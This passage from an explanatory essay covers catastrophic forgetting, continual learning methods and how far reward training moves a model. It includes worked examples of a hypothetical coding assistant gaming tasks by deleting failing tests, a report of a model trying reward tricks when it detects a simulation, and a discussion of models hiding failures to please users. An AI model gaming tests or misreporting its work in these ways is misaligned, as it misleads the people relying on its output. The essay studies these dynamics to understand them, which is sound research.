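| Medical questions | 30.1 / 65.5 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT learned more than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot much less. A repair method that fine-tunes the model and then trains it back towards the original on general requests recovered only about half of the loss on the chemistry task.

The averages hide a drop on IFEval, one of the six benchmarks, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a length limit. After the chemistry training, SDFT's IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 66.8, while its coding score rose. Ordinary fine-tuning cut IFEval by 39 points, to 35.3, but took only 7 points off MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Models mostly learn to follow instructions after pretraining, so this pattern is what one would expect if new training first erodes what a model learned last, although the evidence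 is only one benchmark and one model.

SDFT also helps when the demonstrations contain answers without any reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think writes out long reasoning before it answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on bare medical answers cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by about 30%. SDFT raised its accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of their length.

#### Compared with putting the facts in context

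The same researchers tested new facts with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model couldn't have seen in pretraining. The model got 91% of the answers completely right when a retrieval system always put the correct article in its context. Without retrieval, it got 89% after SDFT, 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 9% after plain training on the articles. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it got 100% with retrieval, 98% after SDFT and 80% after fine-tuning.

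The result gives little reason to prefer weights for storing facts, since the version with fixed weights still scored higher. It is still impressive that a model can remember an article almost as well as it can read one. Real retrieval would sometimes fetch the wrong article, which would strengthen the case for weights. But SDFT's teacher had worked answers as well as the articles, and SDFT's score dropped to 75% when the teacher had only the articles.

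Weight updates should have a bigger advantage with skills, which are harder to look up, but the skill experiments include no such comparison. Nobody tested how much of the gain from 32% to 70% the model could achieve with twenty solved chemistry problems in its context.

#### Costs and limits

SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. It also depends on the model being good at learning from context, because the teacher is the same model with a demonstration in its context. On the chemistry task, SDFT scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points higher with 7 billion weights and seven points higher with 14 billion. It had trouble with large changes, such as turning a model that answers immediately into one that reasons first. Students also sometimes copied the teacher's phrasing, opening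 with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

The teacher also changes during training. Freezing it kept training stable but the student learned less, and using the latest student as the teacher made training unstable. The researchers settled on a running average, in which the teacher moves a small step towards the student after each update. With a step of 2%, the original weights make up 13% of the teacher after 100 updates and less than 2% after 200. SDFT therefore keeps the student near a moving teacher, and nothing in the method ties either of them to the tested checkpoint.

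*iSDFT* (2026), a follow-up, argues that the method also pushes the student all the way to the teacher at every step, which favours learning over stability as strongly as possible. In an ICML talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan proposes that learning from context has another benefit, because a model that can tell from its context which task it is doing could direct its weight updates more precisely.

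### Hundreds of updates in a row

Most of the results so far come from one round of training on one task. A deployed model would have to keep working through many rounds, and there is much less evidence on whether it can.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* tests SDFT by training a single model on three tasks in sequence. The model kept what it had learned, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training moved on to the next task. Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to update a model on eight passages in sequence, retesting it on the earlier passages after each update. Its scores on those passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. This is roughly what one should expect, since SEAL has nothing to prevent forgetting.

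The longest sequence comes from Lin and colleagues, whose method, sparse memory finetuning, aims to reduce the forgetting that comes from tasks sharing the same weights. They replace an ordinary layer, layer 12 of 22, with a memory of one million slots, each holding 1,024 numbers. The model looks up only a few of these slots for each token. When a new fact arrives, training changes only the slots that the model uses heavily for that fact and rarely for ordinary text.

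To find those slots, they borrow a formula from document search called TF-IDF. The score of slot $i$ is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\ln\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the new batch of text uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches of general text in a reference sample, and $b(i)$ is how many of those batches use the slot. The sample has 1,000 batches. Suppose a slot receives 0.5% of the lookups for a new fact. If only nine of the reference batches use it, its score is 0.005 × 4.6, or 0.023. If all 1,000 use it, perhaps because it helps with grammar, the logarithm is zero and training leaves the slot alone. For single facts, training the 500 highest-scoring slots was enough. Some facts needed far fewer: 25 slots could store the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp*.

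Lin and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, with one update per fact. They measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions, and scored answers by their overlap with the correct wording. The score dropped 89% after full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, but only 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which taught the model just as many of the new facts.

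I trust the ranking more than the percentages. The ordinary model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions when the learning rate was too low for it to learn anything, so an 89% drop is a loss of roughly 0.12. The memory model is also a different network, which had more knowledge stored at the start. The results also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With a simpler one, LoRA kept a score of 0.09 on NaturalQuestions but learned fewer of the new facts. In Lin and colleagues' tests, sparse memory still forgot less when every method used the same optimiser.

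A second test used 1,824 paragraphs from Wikipedia, again one at a time. Full fine-tuning and LoRA did better here because each update contained more varied text. They could match sparse memory on the new material, but they still caused more forgetting.

Each update is sparse, but the combined changes from many updates may not be. A thousand updates of 500 slots each could change up to half of the million slots if they rarely overlapped. The experiment ends too early to show what happens when the memory fills up. The method also needs a network with memory slots, which most released models don't have. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing pretrained models and reports that this caused minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

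### Repeated personalisation with LoRA

A phone or laptop could repeatedly adapt a small model to its owner without sending any data elsewhere. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) tested a simplified version of this in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*. They used three models of about a billion weights or fewer. For each, they trained a single rank-8 LoRA adapter first to classify central bankers' statements as favouring higher or lower interest rates, then to answer school science questions, and then to do arithmetic, without replaying earlier examples. Each task had 500 training examples, and the whole sequence took fewer than 100 weight updates.

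After each task, they measured accuracy on all three. They also measured KL divergence from the original model on a fixed set of other prompts. The starting averages below follow from the gains they report.

| Model | Average accuracy before | After three tasks | Divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0% | 59.1% | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5% | 48.5% | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4% | 32.0% | 8.0 |

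The same procedure helped one model a lot, helped another a little and made the third worse. Gemma lost an average of 19 percentage points on the first two tasks compared with its scores just after learning them, while Qwen gained 3. Paula and colleagues write that personalisation made both Gemma and Llama worse than at the start, but Llama got worse only at arithmetic, and its average over the three tasks went up.

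Strangely, training on arithmetic made all three models worse at arithmetic. Llama's score fell from 44% to 24%. This is probably because the training answers were bare numbers, which taught the models to give a number without working through the problem. That would match what happened to the Olmo model when it trained on bare medical answers. If so, the models got worse because they learned an unwanted way of answering from the data, rather than because they forgot arithmetic in the usual sense.

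The study also shows that a low rank does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. The adapter never exceeded rank 8, yet Gemma moved 8 nats from its original behaviour, which means that the tokens the new Gemma prefers are typically about 3,000 times as likely as they were before. This probably overstates the change in Gemma's character, because the measurement covers only the first token of each reply. A model that used to begin with "The answer is" and now begins with the answer would look very different by this measure.

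Across all the checkpoints, larger divergence correlated with lower accuracy (−0.68). The correlation was −0.85 when the tasks came in the original order but only −0.29 in the reverse order, which could be chance with nine checkpoints. Gemma's accuracy was highest after the first task, when its divergence was already 3 nats. Qwen finished with about the same divergence and the best accuracy of the three models. Paula and colleagues would like future systems to stop or undo training automatically when the divergence gets too large, but their results don't provide a single threshold that would work for all three models.

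### How far this is from learning on the job

In all of these experiments, somebody had already turned experience into clean training data: questions with answers for SEAL, expert demonstrations for SDFT, and true statements in several wordings for sparse memory finetuning. Office work produces very little data like this. Suppose a coding assistant submits a change, and a colleague rewrites half of it and merges the result without comment. The original code might have been wrong, or not to the colleague's taste, or fine until the plan changed that morning. A human employee could often guess the reason or ask, but a training procedure needs it settled before updating the weights, and the arithmetic result shows what happens when a model learns the wrong lesson from its data. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* leaves learning from user conversations and imperfect demonstrations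 to future work. Cursor handles the problem by using its customers' reactions as a reward, which creates other problems.

The sequences are also short. One update every working day for six months would be about 130 updates, each about something slightly different. SDFT has been shown to handle three tasks in a row. Sparse memory finetuning has handled many more updates, but they all taught facts for answering questions rather than skills. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking facts up already works well, and they hope to extend the method to tasks like coding, where looking things up doesn't work well. An employee's lessons also depend on one another and sometimes replace one another. None of these sequences includes a fact that later becomes false, so they don't show whether a model can drop an old lesson while keeping the rest.

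The main experiments used models of between 0.8 and 14 billion weights, far smaller than the ones companies sell for difficult work. SDFT worked better on larger models, but catastrophic forgetting may get worse with size. A method that works at 7 billion weights could therefore do better or worse on a much larger model, and the only way to find out is to try it.

Finally, these experiments measure abilities, such as general knowledge, coding and following instructions. Their closest measure of conduct is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. SDFT left that score almost unchanged, while ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry lowered it from 47.9 to 36.8. None of the experiments tested whether the model trained on chemistry would still refuse to help someone make a poison.

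## How far reward training moves a model from its starting point

How far reinforcement learning moves a model depends on how strongly the reward favours unusual behaviour and on what limits the change. Developers often limit it by penalising the model's KL divergence from a fixed copy, called the reference model. If training worked perfectly, an exact formula would give the end point. It shows that many small steps, each well restrained, can still add up to behaviour determined mainly by the reward.

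### What the penalty allows

Call the reference model $\pi_0$, the model in training $\pi$, and the reward for an answer $r(y)$. Training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for each nat of divergence from the starting model. At a $\beta$ of 0.2, a model that moves 2 nats needs its average reward to rise by more than 0.4 to outweigh the penalty.

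To find the best policy, write out the divergence and put everything under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1, so divide each by their total, $Z$. That gives a proper probability distribution,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

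The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update in which the pretrained model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

Suppose that CodeBot, the made-up coding assistant, meets a bug it can't fix. It admits this 99% of the time, for a reward of 0. The other 1% of the time it games the task by deleting the failing test, for a reward of 1. The formula multiplies the weight of the gaming answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the honest one alone:

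| $\beta$ | Multiplier | Gaming after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

Halving $\beta$ squares the multiplier, so the penalty can go from weak to useless over a fairly narrow range.

The formula also gives some reason to expect humanlike behaviour to survive. In this idealised setting, two answers that earn the same reward keep the same relative odds. If CodeBot apologises in three quarters of its honest answers before training and the reward ignores apologies, it will still apologise in three quarters of its honest answers afterwards, even if training makes honest answers rarer.

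When $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, is small, even tiny differences in reward can greatly change which answers a model gives. NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run with $\beta$ set to 0.0001. At that value, if one answer earns just 0.01 more reward than another, the odds of the model giving it instead of the other are multiplied by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. If apologising made answers slightly longer and the reward slightly penalised length, the model would stop apologising.

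Real runs stop long before they reach such an optimum, and stopping early may limit drift more than the penalty does. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping the run once the divergence reaches a threshold.

### Moving the reference

As the model improves, it moves further from a fixed reference, until the penalty for that distance outweighs any further gain in reward. ProRL, a 2025 method for very long training runs, addresses this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which covers ProRL in a later revision, standard training stalls after a few hundred steps without such resets.

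Updating the reference model during training is common. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposed it for preference training, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek periodically updated the reference to the latest policy, because a model can move far from its reference over thousands of steps.

The formula shows what a reset does. Each round starts from the result of the one before, so the multipliers compound:

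$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

So $k$ rounds at $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta/k$, a result that *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also derives. With $\beta$ at 1, a single round raised CodeBot's gaming from 1% to only 2.7%. If the developer resets the reference after every round, gaming reaches 7% after two rounds, 17% after three, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten, the same level as after one round with $\beta$ at 0.1.

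Each round changes the model only slightly. The first moves it about 0.01 nats, and the fifth, the largest, moves it about 0.12. All ten rounds sum to roughly 0.5 nats, yet the final policy is about 4.6 nats from the original. KL divergence isn't additive, so a developer who summed the divergence of every round would miss nearly nine tenths of the total, which only a comparison with the original model would reveal.

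*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, also warns that refreshing the reference model weakens the policy's tie to the base model's abilities. If the reference is there to maintain that tie, the guide advises keeping the original, raising $\beta$ and stopping earlier. It also describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300, as the model learns to exploit the reward.

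### What the idealised result leaves out

The formula assumes that training finds every rewarding answer, however rare, but real training can only reinforce answers the model produces. DeepSeek and NVIDIA both used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at one task and credits each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If a group has 16 attempts and each has a 1% chance of gaming, about 15% of groups contain a gaming attempt. The other 85% have no effect on training, because every attempt scored zero. When a group contains a single gaming attempt, that attempt gets a credit of +3.9 and each honest attempt gets −0.26, so CodeBot could learn the trick fairly quickly.

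If the gaming answer had a probability of one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 would contain it. At Byrnes's figure of $10^{-100}$, the answer would still become dominant under the formula once $\beta$ fell below about 0.0043, but no run could sample it directly. A model would have to reach that answer through intermediate steps that were each rewarded and likely enough to be sampled.

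The example also has only one request and two answers, whereas a real network uses the same weights for every request. Learning to delete tests could therefore change how it writes emails, and the formula does not account for that.

Developers can change the reward between rounds, too. In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's team trained a model of 1.5 billion weights in eight stages, resetting the reference when test scores fell or levelled off. In the third stage the model began to repeat its answers and fail to stop, so the team added a penalty for answers that didn't end properly. The ten-round calculation assumes that nobody intervenes in this way. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that models exploited a learned reward less as researchers retrained the reward model each round, although the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting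 from the base policy every round was the most robust choice, but it sacrificed some flexibility.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared resets with a lower $\beta$ in actual training. The two gave similar scores on the learned reward model, as the formula predicts, but resets gave significantly higher scores on the true reward that the learned one was meant to approximate, which the formula can't explain. Resets therefore do more than weaken the penalty, and the calculation above is too pessimistic for at least some real runs.

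Even with a fixed reference, the penalty discourages the model from producing things the reference rarely would, but not from dropping things the reference often did. *ARMOR* (2026) argues that a model can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty, as long as the reference already allowed them. For example, if the reference used some shortcut 10% of the time, a model that uses nothing else has a divergence of only 2.3 nats from it. The divergence in the opposite direction would be infinite, because the new model never does what the old one did the other 90% of the time.

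Developers estimate the penalty from samples, so even its size can be inaccurate. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects a widely used estimator that becomes unreliable when the current model is much less likely than the reference model to produce a token.

### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

Reward training can move a model far from its starting point, but it often does less damage to what the model already knew than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task they ran supervised fine-tuning and GRPO dozens of times with different settings, so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

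The models trained on reward kept nearly all of their performance on six older benchmarks or, for the robot, on opening and closing drawers. Fine-tuned models gained the same new skills only by losing old ones. The difference was largest in maths, where even a small gain on the new task from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the older benchmarks.

To find out why, they built a toy problem on which they could train a small network to completion. The network first learned to recognise clothes and to judge whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. It answers the even-or-odd question with a digit, and any even digit counts as correct for a picture of a 4, so many different policies score 100%. They then trained the network further on digits only and measured how much of its ability to recognise clothes it lost.

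Forgetting correlated with divergence from the original network, measured on the *new* task. A curve based on that divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy problem ($R^2 = 0.96$) and 71% in the language models. The best measure of weight change reached an $R^2$ of only 0.58, and the change in the network's internal activity reached 0.55. Earlier researchers had suggested that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes only a few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that so few weights had changed because a low-precision number format discarded small updates.

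The divergence here is $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the opposite order from the usual penalty, so it does increase when the model drops old behaviour. The usual order predicted forgetting almost as well in the toy problem (0.93).

Two further experiments support their explanation. In the toy problem, they worked out which set of correct labels was closest to the network's original behaviour and fine-tuned on those. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reward is not needed to keep forgetting low. They also compared four training methods on chemistry. The two that used the model's own outputs caused little forgetting, including one that copied the model's correct answers and ignored its mistakes, while the two that used outside answers caused more. This fits the results for self-distillation, which also trains on the model's own attempts.

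#### Close to the start, but still gaming

Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under some simplifying conditions, that this kind of training ends at the policy closest to the starting point among those that get full reward. The full-reward requirement matters a great deal for conduct, because the closest such policy is the original one with every unrewarded answer removed.

Suppose CodeBot fixes a bug 60% of the time, deletes the test 1% of the time and fails 39% of the time, and the reward treats a fix and a deletion alike. Removing the failures leaves 98.4% fixes and 1.6% deletions, so the model still nearly always fixes the bug. With the bug it can't fix, only deletion is rewarded, so the policy closest to the original model that earns full reward deletes the test every time. On this account, the danger comes mainly from tasks where honest work earns no reward, and staying as close as possible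 to a decent model doesn't protect against it there.

### Forgetting over a series of tasks

*RL's Razor* mostly tests one new task at a time. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five tasks in a row: medical questions, navigation, geometry and other maths, visual puzzles, and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because earlier researchers had often used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so the model may have seen similar material in pretraining.

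The table shows average accuracy in per cent, first measured just after each task and then at the end of the series. GSPO is another reinforcement-learning method, and CPO is the researchers' own.

| Method | 2 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.5 → 35.3 | 62.8 → 40.3 | 62.6 → 42.6 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 55.9 → 44.3 | 59.3 → 48.5 | 66.1 → 56.6 |
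| GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8 → 42.3 | 58.7 → 52.2 | not given |
| GSPO | 64.7 → 49.9 | 70.1 → 55.9 | 69.4 → 55.6 |
| CPO | 65.3 → 53.8 | 69.7 → 67.3 | 69.2 → 67.5 |

Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning lost 10 to 15 points through forgetting, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost 20 to 23. The ranking from *RL's Razor* therefore held in a test designed to challenge it. It also held for older abilities. On 11 general benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 59.5% to 53.1% after GRPO and to 44.9% after fine-tuning. But the ranking didn't hold in every case, and some losses were severe. On questions about scanned documents, the largest model dropped from 68% to 43% after GRPO but lost only two points after fine-tuning.

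Luo and colleagues blame the KL penalty for looking in the wrong place. Developers measure it on requests from the current task. If CodeBot is learning to write sorting functions, the penalty compares how the old and new versions write sorting functions. It never checks whether CodeBot still declines to write malware. They show that the expected loss of reward on an old task obeys

$$|\text{loss}| \le B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

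where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $\bar D$ the average divergence per token, *measured on the old task*. With rewards between 0 and 1, a total divergence of 0.02 nats over a whole answer guarantees a loss of at most 10 points. Above 2 nats, the bound guarantees nothing. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, that is an average of just 0.002 nats per token.

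Luo and colleagues' reasoning is sound, but they go too far in claiming that the standard penalty fails to reduce forgetting. GRPO lost about 6.5 points with the penalty in both of the smaller models, compared with about 11 without it. The 2-billion model lost less partly because it had learned less, and it finished lower than it did without the penalty, but the 4-billion model finished higher. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise finds that the penalty has only a modest effect on continual learning. Luo and colleagues also say that Shenfeld and colleagues credit the penalty for some of reinforcement learning's advantage, but Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use one in their experiments.

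Developers often can't measure divergence on old tasks because they no longer have the data. CPO instead records which weights moved most during each earlier task and penalises later changes to them. Protecting randomly chosen weights gave almost no benefit. CPO nearly eliminated forgetting in the two larger models, but the smallest still lost 11.5 points, about the same as with plain GRPO.

The findings are reasonably consistent. Divergence on a new task can predict forgetting when the old abilities respond to training in a similar way, but it becomes a poor guide as the tasks grow less alike, as with sorting a list and refusing to write malware.

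#### Released models, and knowledge that comes back

Both of those experiments used models trained for the purpose. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) instead compared nearly 30 pairs of released models, one from before and one from after some stage of training. It counted the questions that a model got right before and wrong afterwards, because the average score would stay the same if a model lost 10% of its correct answers and gained as many new ones.

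After reasoning training from a base model, forgetting was generally low, but it was moderate for general knowledge (around 10 to 20% of questions) and high for questions about culture. The study grouped reinforcement learning and fine-tuning together because the two behaved similarly. This is hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor*, which found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning. Perhaps companies choose their fine-tuning data more carefully than that paper's experiments did, but the comparison can't show whether they do.

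A model can answer questions wrongly even when it still has the knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a small model facts about invented people and then trained it on new people. Accuracy on the original group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then briefly retrained the model on half of the original questions, and it answered about 96% of the other half correctly. It must therefore have kept the facts and lost only the tendency to produce them.

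The same can happen to a model's conduct. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient agent, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99%. This supports the idea that a good persona can remain available after training has suppressed it, but only for very brief training, and nobody has shown that ten examples would undo a year of reward training.

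### Whether reward training adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reward training only reweights what a model already does, which might seem less threatening, or builds something new. They have argued this mostly using mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave each model many attempts at every problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, so pass@256 can reveal abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

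Models trained on reward solved more problems than the original models when given one try, but the original models overtook them when given many. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its reward-trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. During one training run, first-try success rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) steadily fell. Adding a KL penalty left first-try success about the same but made pass@128 much worse, so the penalty didn't preserve the range of problems the original model could solve.

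Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses had inflated the base models' scores by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest maths problems in one set. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved. Their evidence that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base model is weaker. Part of that evidence is the probability that the base model assigned to that reasoning, which they measured for only two problems.

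Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, whereas copying a stronger model can teach it new ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an opposing view, that models can discover new solutions given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time. Long runs such as ProRL, which uses a moving reference, are meant to provide that time. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* reports gains of 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but these are first-try scores, which Yue and colleagues would expect to rise even if the model had learned no new solutions.

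Later results suggest that both sides were partly right. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that training made some solvable that the base model had failed in 256 attempts. But the model also stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains. Training only on the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined the network's internal features. Most of those linked to reasoning were already present before training and became stronger, but 13 seemed to appear during training.

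A model can also gain an ability without learning any new reasoning step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time, it completes a 30-step proof about twice in ten million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about one time in five. On a test that allows 256 tries, this improvement looks like a completely new ability, even though training only made familiar steps more reliable. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as "new".

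There is more agreement about what models lose in reward training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses in problems that the base model solves only occasionally. It improves results mostly by protecting the model's ability to solve them, though it tests only one model family on two maths benchmarks. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains that penalising drift from a fixed reference model doesn't help, because a penalty weak enough to let the model improve is too weak to protect its rarer solutions. It proves that regularly resetting the reference can preserve those solutions if each round of training is accurate enough. Resets may therefore be the right choice for keeping abilities, but they also remove the tie to the original model's behaviour.

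### Which results bear on dominance by reward

Nearly all the studies of forgetting count questions that a model can no longer answer, so they don't test Byrnes's claim that reward will eventually determine what a model does. A model could lose much of its factual knowledge and stay honest, or start lying whenever lying was rewarded without forgetting any facts. At most, these studies show how habits that the reward neither encourages nor discourages might be lost as a side effect of training. The safety experiment by Zheng and colleagues does measure behaviour, but it used supervised training, not reward.

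The formula for the KL penalty is directly relevant to whether reward comes to dominate a model's other behaviour, but it assumes a perfect optimiser and a reward that nobody corrects. The closest measurements come from the runs where reward rose as held-out scores fell, and from Yue and colleagues' finding that rarer solutions were lost. Reward crowded out other behaviour in both cases, but the behaviour at issue in those tasks was mostly how to solve a problem.

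The dispute over whether reward training adds new abilities matters less for conduct than it seems. Pretraining text contains many examples of lying and cheating, so a model could become dishonest without gaining a new ability. The dispute matters more for Byrnes's more distant scenario, because a system that founds new sciences would need far more novelty than anyone has yet measured.

A direct test would be to save a copy of the model at every reset during one of these long runs, then compare each copy's behaviour with the original model's on requests that the reward didn't cover. NVIDIA's team monitored its run with competition maths, programming, science questions, instruction-following and a graph-colouring puzzle, none of which was designed to detect whether the model had become less honest.

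## What a model learns when live user feedback is the reward

In most of the reward-training experiments described so far, a program computed the reward by checking an answer. A company that trains on live use has to get its reward from how people react to the model's output, such as keeping the code it wrote, complaining, or tapping a heart. These reactions cover things that no test suite covers, and training on them has improved real products. But people only react to what they notice, so a model can sometimes score better by pleasing them or hiding a failure instead of doing the task.

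### Rewarding accepted suggestions

Cursor first trained this way on Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

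$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounted for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other places in the code.

Training follows the policy gradient,

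$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;R(s,a)\big]$$

where $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is what the model did and $R$ is the reward. For each action, training finds the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. It moves the weights in that direction if the reward was positive and in the opposite direction if it was negative. The formula is only exact for actions taken by the current model, so each update makes the existing data slightly out of date. Cursor's answer was to release the new version and collect fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so there was plenty.

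The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer bad ones. These are Cursor's own figures, but one would expect this gain from the reward.

Acceptance is still an imperfect measure of usefulness. GitHub originally optimised its rival product, Copilot, for acceptance rate. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. For example, programmers will nearly always accept a closing bracket, but it saves them only one keystroke. GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

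### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, handles much longer tasks than Tab. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who uses it. Models can also sometimes tell that an environment is fake. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the research lead for Composer 2 describes a model that tries tricks to get reward when it detects a simulation. Training on real work avoids both problems.

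One cycle of Cursor's real-time training went like this:

1. Cursor served a checkpoint to users and collected billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software in the editor recorded how people responded, and Cursor's data systems turned those responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusted all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor ran the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
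5. If the results were good, Cursor released the checkpoint and started again.

The whole cycle took about five hours, short enough that nearly all the data came from the model being trained. Each update needed a large batch because individual reactions are noisy.

Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These results are also the company's own, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. If the percentages are relative and 10 in every 100 messages were dissatisfied follow-ups before, the new rate would be about 9.7 in 100. That would be a modest gain, but worthwhile if Cursor could repeat it many times.

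The first two measures are also probably close to what the training rewarded. They show that the training achieved what it was optimizing for, but they are weaker evidence that Composer's code improved in ways users don't notice quickly.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

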